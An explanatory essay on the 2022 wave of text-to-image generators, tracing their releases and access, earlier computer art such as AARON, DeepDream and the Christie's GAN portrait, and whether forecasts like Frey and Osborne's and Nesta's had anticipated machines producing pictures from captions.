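# The 2022 text-to-image leap and how it compared with expectations

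## What is a text-to-image generator, and what was released in 2022?

A text-to-image generator is a computer program that produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. A user types "a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise", and the program returns such a painting within seconds or minutes. In 2022 four of these generators drew wide attention: DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Imagen from Google, Midjourney from a small company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion from academic and industry researchers working with the company Stability AI. Their best pictures came close to real photographs and to the work of human illustrators, and many researchers, artists and commentators said that they had not expected this so soon. Whether their surprise was justified depends on what people had predicted, which is harder to establish than how they reacted.

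A short prompt leaves most of the picture open. The capybara example comes from *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of its first generator, which uses it to illustrate this difficulty. An endless number of pictures would fit the words, and depending on which way the animal faces, the picture may need a shadow that the prompt never mentions. The generator has to fill in any shadow, along with the pose, the grass and the colour of the light.

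The generator learns this from caption-image pairs, which are pictures together with the text that accompanied them, mostly on web pages. During training, an algorithm runs through the pairs and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its attempt at each picture comes slightly closer to the real one. The first DALL-E had 12 billion weights. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text*, OpenAI trained CLIP, a companion model that scores how well a text fits an image, on 400 million pairs. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled a public collection of more than five billion pairs. Stable Diffusion's developers used a part of it that another model had selected for beauty, based on ratings by early testers.

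A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is one of the two main designs in the recent history of image generation. It trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other scores each image as real or generated. As both improve, the generated images become harder to tell from real ones.

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise, or random specks, from images. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

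GANs were the usual choice for text-to-image work in the years after 2016. The first DALL-E was instead a transformer, the kind of network behind OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, and it produced a picture one small piece at a time, much as GPT-3 produces a sentence. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. The online magazine Vice noted in July 2022 that Midjourney's makers had published nothing about their methods or training data.

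### Releases and access, January 2021 to December 2022

A company could announce a generator long before it let outsiders use it. OpenAI announced the first DALL-E nearly twenty-one months before it opened sign-up for its successor, DALL-E 2, to everyone.

| Date | Release | Who built it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E, announcement | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI |
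| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2, research preview | OpenAI | A few hundred invited users |
| May 2022 | Imagen, research paper | Google Brain | Nobody outside Google |
| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney, open beta | Midjourney, Inc. | Anyone on the chat service Discord |
| 20 July 2022 | DALL-E 2, beta | OpenAI | One million people from the waitlist, in stages |
| Early August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, first stage | Researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, with Stability AI | Researchers, on request |
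| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, public release | The same group | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |
| 28 September 2022 | DALL-E 2 without a waitlist | OpenAI | Anyone who signed up |
| 3 November 2022 | DALL-E for developers | OpenAI | Developers, inside their own apps |
| 5 November 2022 | Midjourney version 4, test version | Midjourney, Inc. | Midjourney's users |
| 7 December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stability AI | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |

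In January 2021, outsiders could do little with DALL-E except view samples on OpenAI's web page, made from captions the company had chosen. For each caption, the researchers generated 512 images and displayed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. The timeline that OpenAI (2022) later published lists two papers between DALL-E and DALL-E 2. In the first, from May 2021, diffusion models outperformed GANs at generating images. The second, from December 2021, described GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image diffusion model.

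Few people could use DALL-E 2 at first. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on harm from AI systems. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. The article reported that about 400 people had access. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* listed them as 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten "creatives" and 165 "company friends", including board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and family of employees. OpenAI's own timeline gives the number as 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. The figures agree if OpenAI left its employees out of the count. By the magazine's breakdown, hardly any working artists could try DALL-E 2 when it appeared.

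Access then widened slowly. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reported for OpenAI on 18 May that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist and had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. The pictures that circulated that spring therefore left out some of the most startling material. On the day of the July beta, a national report carried by the radio station Michigan Public (2022) described the users up to then as a vetted group, mostly researchers, academics, journalists and artists.

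According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), each beta user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four pictures. Users also received the right to sell the pictures they made, including those from the preview months. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) confirms that OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 28 September. From 3 November, developers could build the generator into their own products, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

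Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, described Imagen in a paper about seven weeks after DALL-E 2 appeared. Google published sample pictures but did not release the model. That summer, outsiders had to rely on Google's own examples and measurements to judge Imagen, because they could not test it with awkward prompts, as they soon could with the other new generators.

Midjourney released its first version in February 2022, before DALL-E 2, and a second in April, but the company, led by its founder David Holz, admitted only a limited circle of users until July. The exact opening date is slightly unclear. The company announced the open beta on 12 July, while Vice described a 24-hour trial that began on the night of Monday the 11th and gave way to a fully open beta on Wednesday the 13th. *Midjourney*, a news item The Decoder published later that month, links the new open beta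 to the third version of the model. Once the beta opened, anyone with a Discord account could type a prompt into a chat channel and a bot would return pictures. The first 25 prompts were free, and $10 a month bought 200 more. At four pictures a prompt, that is a little over one cent a picture, compared with about three cents for DALL-E 2.

Stable Diffusion differed from all of these because users could download the model itself. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with support from Stability AI, LAION and other volunteer research communities. The announcement covered a first release to researchers only, which Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* places earlier in August. On 22 August the group published the code and trained weights for everyone. Engineers call this an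 open-weights release because anyone can download, run and modify the trained model. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison contrasted this with DALL-E in his blog post *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), writing that "they released the whole thing".

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory as the requirement and recommends an Nvidia card. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), most recent consumer hardware would do. People without a suitable card could use an online demo. The licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust its settings. Unlike OpenAI, which could refuse a prompt or close an account, Stability AI had no such control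 over copies on people's own computers.

The pace of new versions did not slow before the end of the year. Midjourney began testing its fourth version in early November, and Wikipedia's *Stable Diffusion* dates Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 7 December.

Before mid-July 2022, members of the public needed an invitation to use any of the four. Many had instead used Craiyon, first called DALL-E mini, a much weaker imitation of the first DALL-E that anyone could use free online. Six weeks later, two of the four were open to everyone, and OpenAI was working through a waitlist of a million people for the third. Most people had not followed the field's progress through its papers, as researchers had, so they saw the results all at once.

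### Three meanings of "surprise"

This difference in timing is one reason to be careful with the word "surprise". It can mean that events differed from a forecast, that they contradicted a widely held belief, or that people felt surprised, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

If a researcher had predicted in 2018 that no program would draw a convincing photograph from an arbitrary sentence before 2030, a reader at the end of 2022 could have largely settled the matter by looking at the pictures. There would still have been room to argue over "convincing", and also over "arbitrary", because the generators of 2022 muddled some quite simple prompts. Probability forecasts are harder to prove wrong. Someone who gave the event a one-in-ten chance by 2022 was not wrong when it happened, and only a series of such forecasts could show that the forecaster's judgement was poor.

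A general belief, such as the belief that machines would take over routine work first and art last, is looser. It has no single author and usually no date, and it can be wrong without any dated prediction having failed. Showing that people held it requires surveys or texts from the time, and showing that it was wrong requires stating what it ruled out. A program that makes admired pictures on demand refutes the claim that computers cannot make admired pictures, but it may have little effect on the claim that computers cannot be creative.

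When people say afterwards, "I never thought I would see this so soon," the remark is evidence about them, including how closely they had been following the field. An illustrator who had never heard of the first DALL-E and tried Midjourney in July 2022 could reasonably have been astonished, whatever experts had forecast. Admiration is also easily mistaken for surprise. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called DALL-E 2 "incredibly powerful" in the report that Michigan Public carried, but we can't tell from that whether he had expected it.

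In their January 2021 announcement of DALL-E, OpenAI's researchers described how it could redraw an existing picture in response to a suitable prompt, and wrote, "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge". They wrote this after seeing the result, but in the same document that made it public, and they added that they had changed nothing in the network or its training to encourage the ability. Their report is therefore better evidence of what they expected than a recollection from a year or two later.

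Later recollections are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe that they, or any sensible person, could have predicted it. Alone, this bias would make people understate how surprised they had been. Other memory errors have the opposite effect. A story in which nobody predicted the outcome is more fun to tell, and a person who had no opinion about computer art in 2019 can easily remember having been sceptical. Correcting for these errors requires knowing which of them affected a given recollection.

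A dated forecast is the best evidence of what people expected, because its author could not have known the outcome. The next best is a general belief documented in texts or surveys from the time. Reported feelings are the weakest evidence of what people thought in 2019, though they are the best evidence of how 2022 felt to them. A convenient dividing line is 6 April 2022, when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, but the year of a statement matters even before then. A forecast from March 2022 is much weaker evidence of how foreseeable the jump was than one from 2018, because its author could already have read the GLIDE paper.

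## What could machines draw before 2021?

Computers had been making pictures for decades by 2021, and some of the pictures had hung in museums or sold at auction. Well-known examples are AARON, a drawing program that the British painter Harold Cohen began in the early 1970s; DeepDream, a 2015 Google technique that filled photographs with dreamlike animals; and the program behind *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018. None of the three could make a picture from a written description. Neural networks that could do this appeared in research papers from 2015 onwards, but their pictures were much cruder.

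### AARON's hand-written rules

Cohen joined the University of California, San Diego, in 1968. Futility Closet's *Turing's Paintbrush* (2015) dates AARON's first drawings to 1973, while Cohen placed its beginnings in the mid-1970s. He wanted to know how little it takes for people to see a set of marks as an image. To find out, he turned part of what he knew from years of painting into rules for a computer.

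Cohen's *What is an Image?*, which he was still writing in December 1978, described about 300 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". One typical rule made the program's next figure closed if the last one was open, the drawing already held a certain number of figures, enough of those were open, and enough paper was free. Other rules chose its shape by weighted chance, giving it two sides half the time and three sides 32% of the time. Once the program had drawn the outline, further rules determined whether to divide the figure, shade it or draw something inside it.

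To draw a line, the program chose a start, an end and the pen's direction at each. It set imaginary signposts along the way and steered towards each one, turning to the next before it got there. A single line took 20 or 30 rules. For exhibitions, Cohen built a two-wheeled robot, which he called a turtle, to carry a pen across large sheets of paper. He found that its lines looked more like freehand drawing than the earlier ones had. The program never looked at pictures. It kept a record of the drawing in progress so that new figures did not run over old ones, and it started every drawing from scratch.

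AARON drew in public at the Documenta exhibition in Kassel and at the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam, where almost half a million people could watch it over nearly five months. By Cohen's account, nearly all visitors first assumed that a human artist had made the drawings in advance and fed them to the machine. Most saw landscapes with animals in them, and one recognised San Francisco's Twin Peaks. A very small number insisted that the drawings were random squiggles. Cohen kept no formal records of his conversations with visitors and had an obvious stake in their reactions, but the philosopher David Carrier, quoted by Futility Closet, also wrote that most viewers found recognisable shapes in AARON's work.

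Drawing recognisable people took much longer, because AARON's repertoire could grow only as fast as Cohen could program it. Cohen (1994), in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, described programming the human body part by part. AARON never erased anything, so it had to draw the nearest things first, and it needed rules to work out which those were. One rule compared the positions of the left wrist, left elbow and both shoulders to decide whether to draw the arm before the torso. Cohen spent almost two months on heads and faces so that AARON could produce a likeness of a poet for a book cover. He expected to need two or three weeks to teach it to fill irregular shapes with a brush, but it took most of a year. According to Outland's *Postcards from the Gameworld*, he later claimed to have written up to four thousand rules for the head alone.

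"AARON is not an artist," Cohen wrote in the 1978 paper, noting that the program did not learn and could not tell whether one of its drawings was better than another. By 1994 he was claiming that AARON's work held its own beside human work and that the program produced it without his intervention. He still did not think this showed that machines could think or create, only that they could do some things people had assumed required thought.

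"Without his intervention" needs some qualification. According to a thesis on the Computer Arts Society's website, whose writer had talked with Cohen, he changed variables in the code before a run. He had also chosen every subject the program could draw. Some writers on early computer art blamed its poor reputation on programmers with no training in art and counted Cohen among the few exceptions, which credits his skill as a painter more than his program. Cohen complained in 1994 that few art writers would tackle the technology and few scientists the art. Boing Boing's *How an AI drawing program shook the art world in the 1970s* (2023) quotes his 1982 prediction that advances in AI would cause a "cultural shock-wave of unprecedented proportions".

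### DeepDream

DeepDream began as a way to look inside a network that recognises images. Such a network often has 10 to 30 stacked layers of artificial neurons. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last layers to whole objects. In *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka showed what a layer responds to by altering a picture until the layer responded more strongly.

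Ordinary training changes a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. DeepDream does the reverse. A user gives the network a photograph and picks a layer, and the program applies the same small change again and again:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the picture, as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is a single number that measures how strongly the chosen layer responds to it, such as the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs. The gradient, ∇a(x), gives the rate at which the response would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The step size η scales the gradient to keep each change small. For example, a pixel with a value of 100 and a gradient of 4 changes to 102 when η is 0.5. A pixel with a negative gradient gets darker. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the program recalculates it after every step.

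The strange results come from repetition. If a cloud slightly activates the network's bird-detecting neurons, the first steps make it a little more birdlike, those neurons respond more strongly, and later steps strengthen the resemblance until a detailed bird appears. Choosing a low layer adds strokes and simple ornament, while choosing a high layer adds whole objects. Google's network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so animals appeared throughout its images.

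Mordvintsev and colleagues could also start from random noise and push it towards a category such as "banana". This worked poorly until they added a constraint that made neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as they do in photographs. When they asked for dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms, presumably because few training photographs showed a dumbbell without a weightlifter. The researchers were surprised that a network trained only to tell pictures apart held so much of the information needed to make them. In hindsight this was important, because in 2021 hobbyists steered a similar process with words by using CLIP's score for a sentence in place of a(x).

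Google released the DeepDream code in July 2015. The artist Gene Kogan made animations with it by zooming into its output while switching between layers, and Kogan's *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) mentions "the famous 'puppy slugs'" among the creatures that emerged. Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* called the work "a fascinating leap forward", while Mordvintsev and colleagues only wondered whether neural networks might become a tool for artists. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described what followed as "a small art movement". Artists still had to supply the photograph and choose the layer, and they could not ask for a particular scene.

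### *Edmond de Belamy* and the Christie's sale

The portrait came from a GAN. Its makers, a Paris collective called Obvious, signed it with the formula that the GAN's two networks compete over:

min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

G is the generator, which turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). D is the discriminator, which scores any image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be real. E is the average, over real pictures x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The sum is highest, close to zero, when D gives real pictures scores near 1 and generated ones scores near 0. With natural logarithms, a discriminator that gives 0.9 to real pictures and 0.1 to generated ones reaches about −0.21. One that cannot distinguish the two gives 0.5 to everything and reaches about −1.39. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. Ian Goodfellow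 and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, proved that the game reaches its optimum exactly when the generated pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones. "Belamy" is a pun on Goodfellow's name.

The formula has no term for a description, so nobody could ask this GAN for an old man or a blue coat. Obvious trained it on 15,000 portraits, and anyone who wanted a different picture had to feed in new random numbers and choose among the results. The group printed its choice on canvas, and Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Portrait Sells for $432,500 in an Auction First* described the portrait as "a blurry and unfinished image of a man".

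Christie's estimated that the AI-generated portrait would sell for $7,000 to $10,000. Cohn (2018) reported in The New York Times that bidding on 25 October lasted just under seven minutes and that an anonymous telephone bidder won. The winning bid was $350,000, and fees brought the total to $432,500, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*. A Warhol print and a Lichtenstein bronze that hung near the portrait together sold for less than half as much.

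The dispute over authorship had begun before the sale. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had put his GAN code and trained networks online more than a year earlier. Just before the auction, he posted the Christie's portrait beside his network's output and asked whether Obvious had "really just used my network". Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500* found a public exchange on the code-sharing site GitHub in which Hugo Caselles-Dupré of Obvious had asked Barrat for a version that produced larger pictures. Caselles-Dupré had not mentioned any plan to sell the results, according to London Review of Books' *Fool the Discriminator*. *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018) reported that Barrat had released the code under an open-source licence, so the quarrel was mainly about credit.

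Other artists who worked with GANs objected more to how Obvious and the auction house presented the picture. Christie's called it "not the product of a human mind". Shortly before the sale, Artnome (2018) reported that many people in AI art had come to despise Obvious for false claims about what AI could do, and asked why the group had implied that machines did all the work. The Next Web's *Someone paid $432K for art generated by an open source neural network* described the group's contribution as running someone else's code, picking a few outputs and marketing them. The German artist Mario Klingemann wondered why Obvious had not declared the portrait an "AI-readymade", a reference to the ordinary objects that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art.

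The critics disagreed about who deserved the credit, but they agreed that it belonged to people. The following March, Sotheby's offered an installation by Klingemann that generated an endless stream of portraits. Vincent (2019), in *A never-ending stream of AI art goes up for auction*, called training an algorithm to generate art "in some ways, the easy part". Klingemann told him that the hard part was knowing what to do with all the images.

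### The first networks that took captions

While the art world argued over portraits whose appearance nobody could specify in advance, researchers were trying to generate pictures from sentences. Their early standard of success was modest. *DRAW* (2015) described its network's pictures of house numbers as "highly realistic". Later that year, a group at the University of Toronto extended DRAW to accept captions and called the result alignDRAW.

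In *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (2015), Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues trained a neural network on 82,783 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. The network drew each picture in 32 steps. At each step it gave every word in the caption a weight, and the weighted mixture guided the patch it added next. To test whether the network was only copying, the researchers asked for things it had not seen. Every school bus mentioned in the training captions was yellow, but the network could draw a red, green or blue one. It also produced a recognisable attempt at "A stop sign is flying in blue skies".

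The model could not draw fine detail. When the researchers changed "dog" to "cat" in a caption, they got an animal-like shape that could have been either. The pictures were slightly blurry, so the researchers added a GAN at the end to sharpen the edges, but the sharpened versions did considerably worse in a test of matching pictures to captions.

Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, built the whole system as a GAN and narrowed the subject mainly to birds and flowers. They used 11,788 photographs of birds and 8,189 of flowers, each with five captions. A separate network turned each caption into a list of numbers, which went to both the generator and the discriminator. The generated images measured 64 by 64 pixels.

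A discriminator that sees only real pictures with the right captions, and generated pictures, can do well for a long time by judging realism and ignoring the words. Reed and colleagues added real pictures with the wrong captions and trained the discriminator to reject those too. They also averaged the numbers representing pairs of captions, which gave the generator extra descriptions to train on that nobody had to write. With the averaging, the network drew plausible birds from captions about species it had never seen, such as one with a pink breast and crown, while without it some of the colours were right but the birds did not look real.

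The same method did much worse on COCO's everyday scenes. Reed and colleagues wrote that the pictures were sharp and looked encouraging from a distance, but that up close the baseball players were "human-like blobs". They opened the paper by saying that current AI systems were "still far from this goal" of generating realistic images from text. Some later work kept to the easier material. The network in *Adversarial nets with perceptual losses for text-to-image synthesis* (2017), for example, learned from the same bird and flower pictures.

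A larger step came at the end of 2017 with *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which drew each picture in three stages, at 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. The first stage sketched rough shapes and colours from a summary of the whole sentence. The two later stages drew each region using the words most relevant to it, so the area around a bird's head could depend heavily on "short beak".

The researchers measured quality with the inception score, which rises when an image-recognition network classifies each picture confidently and when the pictures vary. AttnGAN raised the best score on birds from 3.82 to 4.36, and on COCO from 9.58 to 25.89. This score ignores the caption, so they also tested whether a program could pick the right caption for a generated picture out of 100. It succeeded for 68% of the birds and 85% of the COCO scenes. Those figures probably overstate how well the pictures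 matched their captions, because the network that picked the captions had also helped to train AttnGAN.

The remaining faults differed from those of 2015. AttnGAN's pictures could be sharp and detailed but still show birds with several heads, eyes or tails. Xu and colleagues blamed a weakness at "capturing global coherent structures", meaning that each part could look right while the whole did not. They too tried an unlikely stop sign, this time floating on a lake, and judged that the picture reflected the caption, but conceded that their COCO scenes looked less like photographs than their birds did.

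### What an observer could have expected in 2020

Someone who had followed AARON, DeepDream and the Christie's sale could reasonably have concluded that machine art depended on the person behind it. Cohen wrote the rules, DeepDream's users chose the photograph and the layer, and Obvious picked which portraits to print. But the person needed less and less training in art. AARON relied on a professional painter's knowledge and two decades of his work, whereas the members of Obvious, according to Artnome, had no artistic training and sold their first piece at Christie's. By 2018 the human contribution was largely choosing the material and picking the best result, which are much easier than drawing.

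The research papers gave more reason for optimism than the pictures did. In 2015, images generated from captions were small and blurred, with only 1,024 pixels. Two years later they had 65,536 pixels, 64 times as many, and the best were crisp. Anyone who extended that trend would not have expected size or sharpness to hold the field back for long.

Progress on content was less even. GANs did best when they had only one kind of thing to draw. By the end of 2018 StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia, could produce portraits of invented people at 1,024 pixels a side, without captions. Scenes with several objects were still incoherent. From this record, a sensible forecaster would have expected convincing birds and faces on request fairly soon, and pictures of arbitrary sentences some time later. The jump in AttnGAN's COCO score was a reason to expect pictures of arbitrary sentences sooner,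 though the birds with several heads could justify caution. None of the three caption papers used more than about 83,000 captioned pictures, so they couldn't show what a far larger collection would do.

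## What had people predicted about machines doing creative work?

People argued about whether machines could create long before any machine could draw. Most of these arguments were about what was possible in principle, not when it would happen. The best-known dated estimates, from a study of jobs, put creative work among the last things computers would take over. A large survey of AI researchers produced much earlier dates for some creative tasks, but it included no question about making pictures from captions.

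### Lovelace's objection and Boden's three kinds of creativity

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform (quoted in The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition*, 2025). Alan Turing called this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in 1950 and replied that machines often took him by surprise.

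Her description fits AARON well, because Cohen had to work out the rules for a figure before the program could draw one. It fits a trained network less well. In 2015, Toronto researchers got a network to produce a picture of a green school bus without knowing how to order a computer to draw one. They had only trained the network on captioned photographs. People can still disagree about whether it originated the green bus.

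Some computer scientists turned the objection into a test. *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015), a report for the British innovation charity Nesta, describes two versions. Under one from 2001, a machine passes if it creates something, such as a story, and its programmer cannot explain how. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed an easier one in 2014, which requires a machine to produce a poem, story, painting or building design that meets a human evaluator's requirements. Anyone who typed a prompt into an image generator in 2022 and checked the picture against it was running something close to Riedl's test. However, Riedl proposed the test to assess machines, not to predict when one would pass.

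Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, wrote an influential account of what machine creativity would involve. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) disputes the view, which she expected many readers to hold, that computers and creativity have nothing to do with each other. It defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable, and divides it into three kinds.

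Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, according to a review of Boden's book in New Art Examiner. The Toronto network's stop sign in a blue sky is a simple example. Exploratory creativity works within an existing style of thinking, which Boden called a conceptual space, and finds things the style permits that nobody has made yet. AARON did this each time it drew a new figure under Cohen's rules. Transformational creativity changes the style itself. According to the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), in the deepest cases someone thinks something their old way of thinking had ruled out. The painters who gave up single-point perspective in the early twentieth century are an example.

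Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI could model all three kinds of creativity, which are combination, exploration and transformation. She wrote that lesser examples of AI creativity "already abound". She did not promise a new Shakespeare, though she thought a new Mozart somewhat less remote than most people imagined, and she set no dates. Her categories help in judging later predictions, because illustrating a prompt calls for combination and exploration but rarely for transformation. Someone who thought that no machine would ever invent a style as new as Cubism could consistently have expected one to produce a convincing picture of a capybara at sunrise by 2022.

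### Frey and Osborne's barriers to automation

In September 2013, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and engineer Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, became famous for concluding that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They also named three "engineering bottlenecks" that would hold computers back: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, dealing with people, and doing creative work.

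Frey and Osborne drew their argument about creativity largely from Boden. They accepted that computers could already make new things, and cited AARON and EMI, David Cope's program that composes music in the manner of particular composers. They thought it was harder to make a program tell good work from bad, because somebody would have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them, and those values vary between cultures and change over time. Unless engineers found a way round this, Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that highly creative jobs would be automated "in the next decades".

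The weak step in Frey and Osborne's argument is the assumption that somebody has to state the values. Goodfellow's GAN, which appeared the following year, included a network that learned to judge pictures from examples, without anyone writing down what made a picture good. It judged only whether a picture looked real, which is far from judging artistic merit. But much commercial illustration needs only to resemble pictures that people already like, and a network can learn that from examples. Frey and Osborne wrote that, given enough data, computers could already automate almost any task outside the bottlenecks, but they didn't expect data to remove the creative one.

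The assumption also appears in the equation they used for the economy:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is total output, L_S is labour that computers can replace, C is the amount of computing equipment, and L_NS is labour that computers cannot replace. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the irreplaceable labour counts. C is added to L_S, so one unit of computing does the work of one unit of replaceable labour. Frey and Osborne defined L_NS as the labour that goes into the three bottleneck tasks, including creative ones. However cheap computers become in this equation, they make creative workers more productive but never replace them. Suppose β is 0.5 and the economy has 50 units of each kind of labour and no computers. Output is 50. Adding 150 units of computing raises it to 100 and doubles what one more unit of creative labour would add, from 0.5 to 1. Frey and Osborne defended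 this split with published research and a workshop of Oxford engineers, and they expected the bottlenecks to give way eventually. But they could not learn from the equation when that would happen, or whether creative work belonged in L_NS.

To score individual jobs, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates the skills each occupation requires. They picked nine ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Two of them, Originality and Fine Arts, represented creativity. Then, with a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, marking a job 1 if computers could do all of it and 0 if not. Fashion designers, landscape architects and head chefs got a 0.

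A statistical program called a classifier learned from those 70 labels how the nine ratings related to automation. It gave each of the 702 occupations a score, f, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converted to a probability of automation. Anything under 30% counted as low risk and anything over 70% as high. Photographers came out at 2.1%, art directors at 2.3%, fine artists (a group that includes painters, sculptors and illustrators) at 4.2%, and graphic designers at 8.2%.

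Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the hand labels and having it predict the other half. Over 100 random splits, it scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The test showed that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it could not show that they were right because, as the researchers noted, nobody can tell whether a job is automatable until someone automates it.

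Frey and Osborne were careful about timing, though not entirely consistent. They described the 47% as jobs that computers could take over within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and declined to predict how long the bottlenecks would last. To warn against such predictions, they quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Yet their passage on creativity gives a rough timeframe, "the next decades". Popular coverage dropped most of the caution. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) advised readers to hone their creative and social skills and added that "it will be quite a while before the machines outpace us" in those areas.

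### Nesta's "Creativity vs. Robots"

Two years later, Frey and Osborne worked with Hasan Bakhshi of Nesta to study creative workers specifically. To identify creative jobs, they repeated the earlier method but asked whether each job required imagination or original ideas to create something.

This time they labelled 120 American occupations. They counted 59 as creative because these matched the 30 occupations on the British government's official list of creative jobs, and chose the other 61 as clear examples of non-creative work, such as judges' law clerks. They trained a classifier on these labels, used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was creative, and converted the results to British job categories. In tests that each held back a tenth of the labels, the classifier averaged 0.958 on the same scale as before.

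Jobs rated more than 70% likely to be creative made up 21% of employment in the United States and 24% in the United Kingdom. They included software developers and civil engineers as well as artists and architects. Bakhshi and colleagues compared these jobs with the 2013 automation risk scores and found that 86% of the highly creative workers in the United States and 87% in the United Kingdom were at low or no risk, and none were at high risk. Frey and Osborne's *Technology at Work* put 12% of British creative jobs at medium risk and concluded, "We find creative jobs to be non-automatable."

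This finding should be read with caution because the creativity and automation-risk scores shared some inputs. Originality and Fine Arts were among the nine ratings behind each job's risk score. The creativity classifier also learned from O*NET ratings, and Bakhshi and colleagues cite the same two as examples. A job that demands great originality would therefore tend to score high on creativity and, on the 2013 labels, low on risk. In the 2013 results, low-risk jobs averaged 51 out of 100 on Originality, and high-risk jobs averaged 32. Bakhshi and colleagues took the absence of high-risk creative jobs as support for the hypothesis that creativity holds back automation, although that hypothesis had helped to shape the scores.

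The result was partly circular. The 2013 classifier had no preset rule that originality lowers a job's risk. It learned this pattern from the 70 labels, and would have learned the reverse if they had marked plenty of original work as automatable. But the people who assigned the labels already regarded creativity as a barrier to automation, so the direction of the finding was mostly built in. The exact percentages were not, because the other seven ratings could push a creative job towards higher risk, and some creative jobs did end up at medium risk. As evidence about what computers would be able to draw, the 86% figure adds very little to the Oxford group's opinion in 2013.

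Bakhshi and colleagues gave independent reasons for their conclusion. They argued that computers do best when someone can specify a task fully and measure success, but struggle with "products whose final form is not fully specified in advance". A picture made from a caption is such a product, and the argument was reasonable in 2015, when the best caption-driven networks still produced tiny, blurred images. The researchers even thought they had understated how safe creative jobs were, because they had left out the new kinds of creative work that computers would make possible.

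Near the start of the report they cautioned that "jobs that are considered creative today may not be so tomorrow". They did not develop the point, and it can mean two things. Computers might learn to do the work, in which case creative jobs are less safe than the headline suggests. Or people might stop calling work creative once a computer can do it. On the second reading, the claim that creative jobs are safe could never be proved wrong, because any job that computers took over would no longer count as creative.

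A poster for prospective students at Norwich University of the Arts, in England, repeats the number without the caveat. It says creative occupations are "highly resistant to automation", with 87% of creative workers at low or no risk. It credits the figure to an "Interdependent Review" and does not mention Nesta. The poster is undated, but the university's website stores it in a folder labelled May 2022, the month after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2.

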